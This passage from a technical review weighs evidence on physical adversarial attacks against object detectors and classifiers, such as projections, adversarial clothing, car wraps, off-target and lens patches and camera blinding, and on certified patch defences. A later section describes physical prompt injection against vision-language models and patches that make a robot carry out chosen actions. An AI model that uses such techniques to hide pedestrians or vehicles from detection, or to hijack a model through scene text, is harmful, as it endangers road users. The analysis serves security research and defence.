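Zhou and colleagues also report an average of about 96% for YOLOv3 within the same narrow range of distances and angles. That figure probably doesn't cover all three light levels, because success at 500 lux and 1.5 metres averaged only 23% over the full 40° sweep. The central 15° makes up 37.5% of that sweep. If the frames were spread evenly, success in the central part was at most 61%, even if every success happened there.

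At 100 lux, the same arithmetic gives about 34% success outside the central part. The attack usually worked from 20° on one side to 7.5° on the other and weakened beyond that range, where the part of the pattern on the back of the car took up less of the view. This fits the geometry of curved targets, on which surfaces already turned away lose visible area fastest.

The Mask R-CNN results are weak evidence of an attack. Without any projection, Mask R-CNN already missed the car in at least a quarter of the frames. The projection raised the miss rate by 20 percentage points at 100 lux and by only 6 at 200 lux. At 500 lux, the detector missed the car less often with the projection than without it. The researchers describe Mask R-CNN as the more resilient of the two models, but it was also worse at recognising this car without the projection. They did not project plain light as a control, so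 it is unclear how much of the effect plain light would have caused.

The study treats distances of 1.5 to 2.5 metres as equivalent to 15 to 25 metres on a road. This scaling is right for the car's size in the picture but not for the light needed. To cover a real car from ten times as far away, the beam would have to light 100 times the area, so the projector would need 100 times the output to keep the same lux on the surface.

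Tests on a scale model also can't show how the projection would look on full-size windows or glossy, curved bodywork, or what confidence score a detector would give a real car on a real road. PAPLA's outdoor test on a parked car is better evidence that projection can work at full scale, but the light levels in that test are unknown.

### One patch or a whole outfit

A person's clothes have a large surface, but it folds, stretches and turns with the body. *UV-Attack* (2025) argues that this makes people harder targets than stop signs or cars, because simple rotations and rigid 3D models don't reproduce wrinkles and changes of pose. Its method models the body's shape separately from the texture of the clothes, so the optimisation can put the same texture on a body in many poses. In physical tests with people moving freely, the attack succeeded with printed clothes 85% of the time.

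Most recent clothing attacks cover the whole outfit. Attackers design a flat texture, which a computer wraps around a 3D figure. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) builds this texture from small camouflage tiles, so that each tile can still have some effect when a fold hides or bends its neighbours.

They also tested five earlier patterns on computer-rendered people, using YOLOv5. They applied each pattern first as a local patch and then repeated it over all the clothing, which allows a direct comparison of the two designs.

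| Pattern | Success as a local patch | Success repeated over all clothing |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch (2019) | 12.6% | 62.1% |
| NatPatch (2021) | 37.7% | 66.7% |
| AdvTexture (2022) | 39.1% | 96.9% |
| T-SEA (2023) | 41.2% | 94.6% |
| AdvReal (2026) | 72.5% | 97.2% |

Randomly generated camouflage over the whole outfit scored 12.8%. The 2019 patch did no better than this until the researchers repeated it across the clothing. Every pattern worked better when it covered more of the wearer, but a single AdvReal patch still beat both AdvPatch and NatPatch spread over the whole body. The repeated AdvReal pattern also caused many false detections, and only 8.4% of the people YOLOv5 reported were real detections of the wearer.

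The results by viewing angle explain much of the gain from covering the whole outfit. The next table compares the best local patch with two all-over designs, AdvCaT from 2023 and AdvTiles. The person faces the camera at 0° and has their back to it at 180°.

| Viewing angle | Random camouflage | AdvReal, local patch | AdvCaT, all over | AdvTiles, all over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 24.0% | 80.8% | 49.0% | 98.3% |
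| 45° | 14.1% | 51.1% | 19.6% | 97.3% |
| 90° | 49.3% | 46.6% | 77.0% | 96.1% |
| 135° | 29.5% | 66.5% | 37.2% | 95.2% |
| 180° | 37.6% | 90.7% | 44.9% | 99.7% |
| 270° | 48.4% | 49.7% | 66.5% | 98.6% |

From the side, AdvReal did no better than random camouflage. YOLOv5 missed about half of the figures in random camouflage from that direction, so a success rate near 50% is no evidence that the patch worked. Without this control, the patch would appear to keep more than half of its head-on success. Its high score from behind suggests that the rendered figures also had a patch on their backs.

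AdvCaT also covered the whole outfit, but at 45° it was only 5.5 points better than random camouflage. An all-over pattern ensures that some of it faces the camera, but the visible part still has to fool the detector from that angle. These tests seem to have been harder for the detector than those in the first table, since random camouflage scored above its earlier 12.8% at every angle.

The camera's height matters in a similar way. When the camera rose from 5° to 30° above the person, AdvReal fell from 85.5% to 49.5%, while AdvTiles fell only from 98.8% to 88.9%. Distance weakened AdvTiles, the all-over pattern, more than height did. It fell from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres, while random camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2%, so its advantage over random camouflage shrank from 79 points to 29.

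### Real clothes on people who turn and move

Wang and colleagues made the AdvTiles clothes and filmed people wearing them. The success rate stayed above 90% at most angles around the full circle. AdvCaT's success rate varied widely, and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. In digital tests, they also found that patterns could work on newer models they weren't made for. A pattern optimised against YOLOv8, a 2023 detector, had a 63.2% success rate on YOLO26, released in 2026.

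Some real adversarial outfits still work less well from the side. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) filmed a person turning in circles 4 metres from the camera and tested the clothes against detectors with added protection against such attacks. The clothes were generally least effective when the person was side-on to the camera, possibly because a torso is narrower from the side and an arm often covers part of it.

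Printed patches on the chest also work best from the front. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* tested a 24 cm square patch head-on and at 30° to either side, with 20 trials at each combination of angle and distance. Success was consistently high head-on and lower from the sides. The patch loses only 13% of its apparent width at 30°, so this test covers only the easier angles. Niederhut's comparison of a single patch with a repeated pattern covers a narrower range still, with the wearer turning only about 20° each way.

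A pattern that works well on a smooth body can fail when the cloth folds. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) compared attacks over whole sequences of movement instead of single frames. Patterns that earlier methods optimised frame by frame succeeded in only about 25% to 40% of cases, whatever the cloth was made of. The paper attributes this to changes in wrinkles, fluttering and the outline of the body. Its method, which optimises over the whole sequence, succeeded in more than 87% of cases at every camera elevation tested.

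Covering parts of the pattern also matters for infrared cameras. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), clothes with insulating patches hid people from the detector at several angles, but they were much less effective when much of the pattern was covered. What remained visible no longer resembled the optimised pattern.

### One panel of a car or all of them

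A car is rigid, but its sides face different directions, so a pattern on one panel quickly goes out of view. The 2022 survey by Wang and colleagues describes this as a basic weakness of patches, which work only from a specific view and are often optimised as flat stickers even when the target is not flat. Camouflage that wraps around the object avoids both problems.

Treating a car as a box makes it possible to estimate how quickly a single panel's share of the car's visible area shrinks as the camera moves. Suppose the car is 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, with sides of equal height, and a distant camera starts directly behind it and moves around it.

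| Camera angle from behind | Pattern on 15% of the rear | Pattern on the whole rear | Pattern on 15% of every side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 15% | 100% | 15% |
| 30° | 6% | 41% | 15% |
| 60° | 3% | 19% | 15% |
| 90° | 0% | 0% | 15% |

Each entry is the share of the visible car that the pattern covers. Even a pattern over the entire rear is out of view once the camera reaches the side, while a much smaller pattern on every side covers the same share from every direction.

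The car tests by Hoory and colleagues do not establish a fixed amount of coverage that works from every angle. Their digital pattern on 15% of the rear usually hid the car, even though the camera moved up to 60° to either side. If the frames were spread evenly across those angles, some attacks must have succeeded when the pattern covered less than 5% of the visible car. With real screens, adding a second screen on the side of the car helped, but the attack still failed in about a quarter of frames.

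Those results support spreading a pattern over several sides of a car, but they don't show that it needs to cover the whole body. The argument for full wraps depends more on geometry and on tests of other objects. The 3D-printed turtle from 2017, covered in an adversarial texture, fooled a classifier in most photographs, and the all-over clothes worked from nearly every direction. A car is much larger, and its windows, lights and wheels break up the texture, so success rates for a full wrap could be quite different.

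### When the target moves

A printed patch moves with its target, but a projection stays where the projector points it, so the target can move out of the light. A moving camera is a smaller problem. The SLAP projection hid a stop sign from an approaching car because the sign and the projector both stayed still.

PAPLA also requires the target to stay in place while the pattern is being optimised. The researchers assume that it does, and give parked vehicles and road signs as examples. They consider printed patches better for moving targets. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, a target moves 4.7 cm between frames of a 30-frame-per-second video, so a fixed beam projecting PAPLA's 4.5 cm patch would miss its intended position on the target after a single frame.

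Zhou and colleagues propose a way to keep a projected pattern in place on a moving car. The attacker would drive at the same speed as the target and project the pattern onto it while a third car approached. They did not test this. In their experiments, the model car and the projector stood still and only the camera moved.

The idea is sound in principle because only relative motion matters, but the tolerance is small. A speed difference of 1 km/h moves the pattern 28 cm along the target every second. To keep the drift within 10 cm for three seconds, the two drivers would have to match their speeds to about 0.1 km/h. If the projecting car tilts by 1° on its suspension, a beam aimed at a target 5 metres away moves by almost 9 cm. Larger patterns could tolerate more error but would need more light.

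The researchers acknowledge that their attack works only on objects that are still or moving slowly relative to the projector, but argue that a few seconds could be enough to cause a crash. Like Lovisotto and colleagues, they expect the attack to work below 400 lux. They also suggest using it on overcast days, which are usually much brighter than that around noon. Their average success rate against YOLOv3 had already fallen to 31% at 200 lux, on a stationary model. The two-vehicle case is therefore a hypothesis that faces serious obstacles, and their results are better evidence for attacks on parked cars.

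Movement is a smaller problem for prints. If a person walks across the view at 1.4 metres a second during a 33-millisecond exposure, like the one in SLAP's dim hall, their clothes move 4.6 cm. That is more than half the width of the 8 cm element repeated across Niederhut's shirt, so the camera would blur much of its detail. In a 9-millisecond exposure, the clothes move only 1.3 cm. A target moving straight towards the camera blurs much less.

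Cao and colleagues tested that easier case with their A4 patch. The pedestrian stood still and faced the camera while a car approached from 20 metres away at about 7 km/h. The detector, YOLOv4-tiny, missed the pedestrian for at most 2.30 seconds without a break. With three earlier patches, the longest such period was between 0.17 and 0.40 seconds under similar conditions.

At 7 km/h, the car covers about 4.5 metres in 2.30 seconds. The whole approach takes about 10 seconds, so the detector must have found the pedestrian at least once before those final 4.5 metres. A car travelling this slowly could still have stopped within that distance. At 50 km/h, it would cross the same distance in about a third of a second and would need roughly 12 metres to brake on a dry road. The patch would have to work from much farther away to prevent a car at that speed from stopping in time.

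## Can an attack work without using the target's surface?

An attacker can change the camera's picture without touching the target, by placing a sign beside the road, putting a sticker on the lens or pointing a light at the camera. These methods are exceptions to Lovisotto and colleagues' suggestion that a shortage of surface limits every kind of physical adversarial example. That suggestion relies on the assumption, which Wang and colleagues state in their 2022 survey, that physical attacks alter the target because nobody can alter the background, such as the sky.

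### How a pattern beside an object can hide it

A global patch, which sits elsewhere in the scene, can change a detector's score for a car, although Brown and colleagues expected a detector to react to a patch only where the patch lay. The units that score a box around the car have receptive fields that also cover the road and nearby objects, so the patch can change the score as long as the score responds to the pixels where the patch sits. The score usually responds less to those pixels than to the pixels on the car, so a global patch generally has to be larger than a patch on the target.

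Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, optimised a global patch against YOLOv3. The older DPatch method, by Liu and colleagues, tried to make the detector report one object at the patch. Lee and Kolter suspect this mostly affects the single grid cell containing the patch, so the detector can report the patch and still find everything else. They instead maximised the detector's error on the real objects, so every cell overlapping one of those objects contributed to that error.

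They also found that DPatch never restricted its colours to valid pixel values. The next table gives mean average precision for both methods, on a scale from 0 to 100, with and without that restriction.

| Method | Impossible colours allowed | Real colours only |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| DPatch | 9.2 | 39.6 |
| Lee and Kolter | 0.25 | 13.8 |

The test with real colours was also harder because the patch changed position, size, angle and brightness. Even so, the result weakens the earlier evidence from DPatch about bicycles, which relied on colours that nobody could print.

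The score fell by 42 points to 13.8 partly because the patch landed at random positions and sometimes covered objects, so the drop doesn't mean that the patch hid three quarters of them. Lee and Kolter say that DPatch with real colours did only slightly better than a random image, so a random image would probably have lowered the score by somewhat less than 16 points. False detections also lower the score. The patch had zebra-like stripes, and zebras scored lowest of all classes, possibly because YOLOv3 reported zebras where the patch was.

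Pavlitskaya and colleagues used a white control patch to remove the effect of simply covering objects, so the success rate they reported for patterns at random positions is a better estimate of what a global patch can do.

Lee and Kolter also printed their patch and showed it to a webcam, but they give no success rate. The patch had less influence on objects farther from it, and it failed to hide those that YOLOv3 detected most confidently. It hid moving objects as long as the patch stayed still, so a global patch doesn't have to track a moving target as a projector does.

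### The range of a global patch

Schack and colleagues made a patch with Lee and Kolter's method and measured how far from an object it still had an effect. They inserted it digitally at many positions around a tennis racket and recorded YOLOv3's confidence score for the racket. The patch lost its effect when its edge was about 400 pixels from the racket's bounding box.

This is the most direct evidence that some patterns can work on a hollow object despite its lack of surface, because the patch could hide the racket without touching it. The racket was still hard to hide, and often needed a larger or closer patch than the other objects did.

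On the 1,280-pixel example camera, 400 pixels corresponds to 4 metres at a distance of 10 metres. But Schack and colleagues normally used a patch a quarter as wide as the picture, and at that distance such a patch would have to be 3.2 metres across. A patch closer to the camera could be smaller.

Lee and Kolter suggest that a sign on the pavement could hide everything from an autonomous car, but the sign's size and position would limit its effect. Suppose the sign is 1 metre wide and its centre is 2 metres to the side of the camera's path. It is a quarter as wide as the picture only when the car is about 3 metres away. By then, half of the sign is out of view, and its near edge is 480 pixels from the centre of the picture, too far to affect an object straight ahead if the 400-pixel limit applies. A different camera or a stronger patch would change these figures.

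Rotation can also defeat the patch. It kept working when Schack and colleagues tilted it up to 40° away from the camera, but not when they turned it more than 20° in the image plane, like a picture hanging crookedly. Tilting a patch by 40° makes it look 23% narrower but keeps it upright. Lee and Kolter trained with in-plane turns of only up to 10°, so training over a wider range might help. This limit may rarely matter when a car's camera views an upright sign.

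Lighting affected the printed patch much more than the digital one. When the room was bright enough to saturate parts of the picture, detection returned to its level without a patch. The print also failed under blue-to-violet light. In one comparison, mean average precision was 0.40 under a real coloured lamp and 0.14 with the best digital imitation of its effect, so the digital test made the patch look much stronger than it was.

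The 400-pixel figure also comes from a digital test, which used one racket in one scene. At the same position, the printed patch was weaker than the digital one, so a printed patch probably has a shorter range.

### Patterns on the ground around a vehicle

Seen from above, an aircraft or a car has plenty of ground around it for a pattern. *CBA* (2023) optimised patterns for the background, leaving the aircraft untouched, and reports that they hid aircraft in physical tests under changing light and viewing angles. In the Jeep test by Hartnett and colleagues, patches on the ground failed, but so did patches on the roof, so the test doesn't contradict this result.

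Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, optimised one patch for a car's roof and a set of patches for the ground around it, then tested both on the YOLOv3 detector. In the digital test, the ground patches worked best, cutting the detector's objectness score (its estimate of how likely a box is to contain an object) by 85.51% on average. In the physical test, the roof patch worked better, cutting the score by 66% to 80%.

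The ground patterns had more area than the roof patch, about 1.9 square metres compared with 1.0. Woo and Lee attribute the roof patch's advantage to its more consistent visibility. Shape may be part of the reason, because the ground patterns were strips 20 cm wide, while the roof patch was 84 cm across its shorter side. In an image where the roof patch is 20 pixels wide, each strip would be less than 5 pixels wide. A pattern placed off the target can be larger, but if it is long and thin, it loses detail with distance, as a pattern on a bicycle tube does.

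### Patterns on the lens

A pattern on the camera lens doesn't use the target's surface, and it stays the same size in the picture no matter how far away the target is. But the attacker needs access to the camera. The pattern also has to work wherever the target appears in the picture, and it can't contain fine detail because the lens can't focus on something so close.

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed small dots on a transparent sticker. Each dot appears in the picture as a faint blur, which they describe by

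$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\gamma$$

where $x$ is the original pixel, $\gamma$ is the colour of the dot and $\alpha$ is its opacity at that pixel. Below a certain size, printing a smaller dot makes the blur more transparent but no smaller.

They filmed three kinds of object through such stickers, with 1,000 frames for each row, and classified the frames with ResNet-50.

| Object and intended label | Correct label | Intended label | Another label |
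|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard as mouse | 27.1% | 54.8% | 18.1% |
| Keyboard as space bar | 32.0% | 52.2% | 15.8% |
| Street sign as guitar pick | 19.4% | 60.5% | 20.1% |
| Street sign as envelope | 22.2% | 52.5% | 25.3% |
| Coffee mug as candle | 33.0% | 42.7% | 24.3% |

The round mug was the hardest of the three to attack, but its shape may not be the reason, because the test used only one mug, with its own intended label. Some of the errors would probably have happened without a sticker, since ResNet-50 correctly labelled only 85% of keyboards and 64% of street signs in ordinary test photographs. But it never labelled those keyboards as a mouse or those signs as a guitar pick, so chance doesn't explain how often the intended labels appeared.

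Hiding one kind of object from a detector while leaving the others visible is harder. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) tried to hide only stop signs from YOLOv5. They put each film on a camera's lens and pointed the camera at a screen showing driving videos. The other objects in the next table are people, bicycles, cars, buses, trucks, traffic lights and fire hydrants, counted together.

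| Film on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised pattern | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Random pattern | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Plain red | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan | 98.9% | 81.6% |

The random pattern hid nearly half as many stop signs as the optimised one, so optimisation accounts for only about 22 of the 42 percentage points. For other objects the two patterns differed by about 2 points, so optimisation added almost nothing except on stop signs. In most scenes YOLOv5 eventually detected the sign, but very late. A film on the lens could therefore be a problem even when a car is approaching the sign and it looks larger in every frame.

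The results provide little evidence about bicycles, because the pattern was optimised to keep the other objects visible and the table combines all seven classes. With the plain films, the detector missed more than 80% of those objects, whatever their shape. Zolfi and colleagues compare this to blocking the lens completely. An attacker who can reach the camera can hide an object with little surface without a sophisticated pattern, but needs one to hide it while leaving other objects visible.

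In *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023), Tiliwalidi, Tian and colleagues used a single translucent strip against a version of YOLOv5 trained on Chinese road signs. Indoors, the attack succeeded in 78.16% of cases with two identical signs in view and 96.31% with two different ones. The gap may come from the counting rule, which counts a label as detected if the detector reports it anywhere. With two identical signs, detecting either one makes the attack fail for both.

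Tiliwalidi and colleagues give the overall outdoor success rate as 88.31% in some parts of their paper and 83.31% in another. Across distances of 4 to 12 metres and three angles, success ranged from 55.56% to 100%, with no steady decline as the camera moved away. This is consistent with a pattern that stays the same size in the image. But the rates varied irregularly, falling in one series from 100% at 5 metres to 60.28% at 6 metres.

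In digital tests on general detectors trained on COCO, a dataset of images of everyday objects, a strip a tenth as wide as the picture succeeded in 33.60% of cases against Faster R-CNN and 44.35% against RetinaNet. A strip of the same width and opacity succeeded in 98.53% of cases against the road-sign detector.

Even the lower figures may overstate how well the attack would work on a real lens. The method searches for a new strip for each picture, whereas a strip on a real lens stays the same for a whole drive. The study also had no control strip, and colour made little difference to its results, so plain obstruction could explain much of the effect.

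*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) lists other variants, including a coloured film between the lens and the target, and translucent stickers that look like raindrops. The newest detector tested in the three lens studies described here was YOLOv5, from 2020, so their success rates may not apply to current models.

### Light shone into the camera

A bright light pointed at the lens can overexpose the picture so badly that no object in it is recognisable, whether a bicycle or a lorry. Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020) reviewed such attacks in *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* and found that one blinding method worked only from 50 to 200 cm away. A sudden light can also disturb a camera's automatic exposure, which then takes roughly one to six seconds to settle.

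Blinding the camera doesn't depend on the target's surface, but it is limited by range and aim, because the beam has to stay on a small lens that may be moving. It also falls outside Modas and colleagues' definition of an adversarial attack, which leaves the information in the signal largely intact. Blinding destroys that information, so a person looking at the overexposed picture couldn't find the bicycle either.

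### Projected pictures of objects that are not there

A projector can also show a picture of a pedestrian or a road sign on a wall or a road. Any suitable surface will do, because there is no target to cover. The limits on light still apply, so the picture would be barely visible in direct sun.

Such an image creates a false object rather than hiding a real one, so it isn't evidence of whether bicycles are hard to hide. The two goals differ in difficulty, because one false box is enough to add an object, while hiding one means suppressing every box the detector would otherwise place on it. Success rates for false objects, such as the nonexistent stop signs in the 2018 sticker tests, therefore don't measure how well hiding works. A false object may make a car brake suddenly, while a hidden one may cause a collision.

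### Vision-language models and robots

The difference between adding a false object and hiding a real one is less clear for a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together. A detector lists every object it finds, so it can still list the real pedestrian when an attack adds a false one. But if someone asks a vision-language model to locate "the pedestrian" and it returns a single box, that box could mark a convincing false pedestrian instead of the real one.

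*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested patches placed on a person. It counts an error when the model draws no box, a box on the patch, or a box somewhere else. It scores only the pictures in which the model can still find the person behind a plain grey patch of the same size, which removes the effect of covering part of the person. Some vision-language models were as vulnerable as ordinary detectors, but the study didn't test patches placed away from the person.

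Attacks on robots are a clearer example of attacks that don't need the target's surface. A vision-language-action model turns camera pictures and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the attacker can put one patch in the robot's field of view but can't change the instruction or the robot. The attacker aims to make the robot carry out a chosen action whenever the patch is visible. The patch doesn't have to cover any particular object, so the attack is limited by whether the camera can see the patch and how much of the picture it fills.

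Text in the scene can have a similar effect, because a model that can read may treat words in a picture as an instruction. Researchers call this prompt injection. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested it on ten models, digitally and with real scenes. The words must be large enough for the model to read, but they can be on any visible surface.

Other recent work is harder to compare with the older range tests. *PhysPatch* (2025) photographed printed patches in ten real scenes to attack multimodal driving models, and shows results for four. *InfraQR* (2026) added a pattern at the edge of infrared images, away from the main object, but only digitally. Measurements of a printed global patch's range against a 2025 or 2026 model are hard to find.

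*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reconstructs a real scene on a computer, checks the reconstruction against real photographs, and maps the viewpoints and distances at which a fixed patch works. The method was designed for patches attached to objects, but the same kind of map could show how quickly a global patch loses its effect.

### How much of the claim survives

A physical attack can work without using the target's surface by changing the background, the lens or the light reaching the camera. The claim by Lovisotto and colleagues therefore holds for attacks that alter the target's own appearance, but not for all physical attacks.

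Lens patterns and blinding are well established as attacks that don't use the target's surface, but they need access to the camera or a position very close to it. Global patches need neither, but the evidence for them is weaker. A pattern beside a racket, which is a hollow object, hid it in a digitally edited picture, and printed patterns have hidden other objects over short distances. Comparing a printed global patch beside a real bicycle with a control patch of the same size in the same place would show whether these attacks matter outside the laboratory.

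## Can defenders rely on these limits?

Defenders can build a defence around a physical limit. For example, if attackers can cover only a small part of a sign, a program can concentrate on cancelling the effect of small patches. The defence then assumes that the limit holds, and it may fail against any attack that exceeds the limit. Defenders use the limit on area most, probably because it is the easiest to write into a proof.

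### A proof that depends on patch size

A defender who knew where a patch was could cover it with a grey square and classify the rest of the picture, and the attacker would have no influence on the answer. In practice the defender doesn't know the position, so *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) covers each position in turn and compares the answers.

The example for the method uses MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The defence assumes a patch of at most 5 by 5 pixels.

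1. The program puts a 7-by-7 grey square in one corner, classifies the picture, moves the square by one pixel and repeats. This gives a 22-by-22 grid of answers.
2. The grey square can hide a 5-pixel patch in three positions across and three down. Somewhere in the grid, then, is a 3-by-3 block of answers that the patch can't affect.
3. The program checks every 3-by-3 block. A block votes for a label if all nine answers agree, and abstains if they don't.
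4. If all the votes are for one label, the program returns that label. If two labels receive votes, it raises an alarm.

Suppose that every block votes for the right label when the picture has no patch. After an attacker adds a patch, there is at least one block that the patch cannot affect, and it still votes for the right label. If the attacker makes another block vote for a wrong label, the program raises an alarm. Otherwise, it returns the right label. McCoyd and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls every answer the patch can affect, so the guarantee covers any pattern on the patch.

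Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which this proof holds. The proof guarantees only that the program will either give the right label or raise an alarm. A car still has to respond to the alarm, and some attackers would be satisfied with causing that response.

The guarantee ends abruptly when the patch is too large. The grey square hides a 6-pixel patch in only two positions across and two down, so the patch can affect every 3-by-3 block. It can't hide an 8-pixel patch at all. If a 60 cm sign filled the picture, the proof would cover a sticker 10.7 cm wide but not one 12.9 cm wide. The larger sticker might still fail, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

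The defence also seems to have a gap at the picture's edges. Fewer than nine positions of the grey square hide a patch within a pixel of the edge, because a 22-by-22 grid doesn't let the square extend past the edge.

McCoyd and colleagues also measured how large a patch had to be to fool their undefended classifiers. Fashion MNIST contains pictures of clothing, also 28 pixels square.

| Patch size | Share of picture | Success on MNIST | Success on Fashion MNIST |
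|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 2.0% | 19% | 27% |
| 5 × 5 | 3.2% | Not given | 50% |
| 6 × 6 | 4.6% | 45% | 60% |
| 8 × 8 | 8.2% | 80% | Not given |

The attacker had to produce one particular, very unlikely label, so an attacker who would accept any wrong label should need a smaller patch. But these were digital patches, and the researchers optimised a new one for each picture and position. On the MNIST pictures where a 6-by-6 patch could fool the classifier, it worked in an average of only 41 of the 529 possible positions.

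The defence uses 5 by 5 pixels because other recent research had used that size. The size isn't based on a measurement of what an attacker can physically attach to an object.

The defence also reduces accuracy on pictures without patches. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the researchers could certify 77.6% of pictures when accuracy without patches was 78.8%. When they adjusted the voting to raise that accuracy to 92.4%, the share they could certify fell to 43.8%.

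### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Most newer masking defences build on PatchCleanser, which Xiang and colleagues published in 2022. It uses two masks, which lets it return a label instead of an alarm.

Suppose a classifier gives the right label for a clean picture under every pair of masks. After an attacker adds a patch, at least one mask, A, hides it completely. The label under A is right, and it stays right whichever second mask the program adds. If another mask, B, gives a wrong label, adding A corrects it. Only the right label can therefore stay the same under every second mask, which lets the program identify it.

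Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, replace the pairs with a single round of masking and report higher certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

| Patch, share of picture | PatchCleanser | CertMask |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.4% | 77.6% |
| 2% | 62.1% | 75.5% |
| 3% | 59.0% | 74.0% |

CertMask's figures need some caution because its certificate may be weaker than PatchCleanser's. In the main tests, exactly six masks hide any patch completely. If exactly six masks give the same label, the program returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one. But a seventh mask could hide enough of the patch to give the right label too. The right label would then appear seven times, and if all the other masks gave the attacker's label, the program would return the wrong one. The published rule doesn't seem to exclude this case.

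Lyu and colleagues also report about 66.8% certified accuracy for patches 130 pixels wide, which would cover a third of the picture. That is hard to reconcile with their own test of mask sizes. A mask has to be larger than the patch it hides, so these patches would need masks more than 130 pixels wide, but in that test masks 120 pixels wide reduced certified accuracy to 62%.

Other defences reach their limit sooner. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that two earlier methods had zero certified accuracy against a patch 96 pixels wide, which covers 18% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture.

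Traffic signs are harder to certify than general photographs. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German road signs, assuming a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. With normally trained classifiers, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the test pictures.

The masks caused the problem because each one covered 8% to 9% of the picture, enough to hide the digits on a speed limit sign, and without its digits a 30 sign looks the same as an 80. For one of the classifiers, the error rate was about 3% with a mask at the border, but 50% to 59% with any of the four central masks.

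Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on masked pictures, which raised certified accuracy to between 53.5% and 60.0%. The better classifier also correctly classified 85.7% of pictures carrying an adversarial patch, compared with 74.6% for PatchCleanser with normal training. The researchers used digital patches and trained each classifier once.

These percentages come from tests on clean pictures before anyone installs the system. On the road, a picture may already carry a patch without the system detecting it. PatchCleanser may still recover the right label, but it can't certify the picture, because hiding the patch changes the classifier's answer. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses up to four masks to certify patched pictures as well, and reports 35.1% certified accuracy for them on ImageNet, with patches only 16 pixels wide.

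### Most physical patches are larger than the certified ones

Researchers usually certify defenses against patches that cover about 2% of the picture. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), for example, follows earlier work in testing patches of 2% to 2.4%. On a picture cropped tightly around a 60 cm stop sign, a square sticker covering 2.4% is about 9 cm on a side.

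Many physical attacks have covered a larger area than these proofs allow. The digital pattern that hid a car from YOLOv2 covered 15% of the car's rear. Of the four patches in the PAPLA comparison, only the plant's would fit within a 2.4% limit. The whole-sign posters and projections far exceed it, and the two-bar stickers break another assumption of these proofs, that there is only one patch.

Measuring patches against the whole camera picture makes them look small enough, but the mask could then hide an entire stop sign, leaving the classifier unable to recognise it. In a picture 416 pixels wide, a patch covering 2.4% of the area is about 64 pixels wide. A mask with the proportions that Saxena and colleagues used would be about 117 pixels wide, while the largest stop sign in the SLAP simulations was 90 pixels wide.

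The defence therefore has to work on a crop, so a detector must find the sign first. Hiding attacks target the detector. A certificate for the classifier is useful against attacks that change a sign's label, but it can't help if the detector misses the sign.

### SentiNet and small salient regions

Some defences assume that the patch is small but come with no proof that they work against it. SentiNet, a detection method from 2018, finds the part of a picture that most influences the classifier's answer and copies it onto harmless pictures. An adversarial patch tends to change the labels the classifier gives those pictures, whereas a region of similar size from an ordinary picture usually doesn't. SentiNet learns the normal range of this effect from harmless pictures and flags anything outside it.

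This test works if the pattern is small and separate from the object. When a projection covers a whole sign, the salient region is roughly the sign itself. Pasting even an untampered stop sign into another picture can change that picture's label, so a high rate of changed labels is no longer suspicious. Lovisotto and colleagues found that their projections evaded SentiNet in 93% to 100% of the frames they tested. A printed poster over the whole sign should cause the same problem, because the test depends on the pattern's size, not on whether it is ink or light.

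### Training against altered pictures

Adversarial training makes no assumption about the area an attack covers. It trains the classifier on adversarially altered images with their correct labels. Lovisotto and colleagues retrained their two sign classifiers on images with small digital changes to every pixel. In ambient light of 120 lux, this cut the projection attack's success rate from 99.96% to 20.23% on GTSRB-CNN and from 100% to 0.06% on LISA-CNN.

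Accuracy on normal signs fell slightly, from 98.47% to 98.08% for GTSRB-CNN and from 95.9% to 95.55% for LISA-CNN, so GTSRB-CNN made about a quarter more errors on those signs.

These results are encouraging, but the test favoured the defender. The researchers optimised the projections against the original classifiers and, as they acknowledge, did not make new ones for the retrained versions. An attacker who knew about the retraining might do better.

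The benefit also varied with the light level. The projection fooled LISA-CNN in less than 1% of frames at every level, but it fooled the retrained GTSRB-CNN in 48.18% of frames at 300 lux, more than twice as often as at 120 lux. Since brighter light weakens a projection, the extra errors probably had another cause, such as glare from the floodlight used in the brighter tests. Defenders therefore can't assume that more light always makes a classifier safer.

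Lovisotto and colleagues also tested a defence that randomly changes the size and position of each picture before it is classified. This might work against fragile patterns, like the digital patches that lost most of their effect when moved by one pixel. But it barely affected the projections at 120 lux, because the researchers had already optimised them over many such changes. At 600 lux it raised GTSRB-CNN's failures from 12.79% to 51.37%, because the randomisation made the classifier less accurate.

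### Academic attacks on commercial cars

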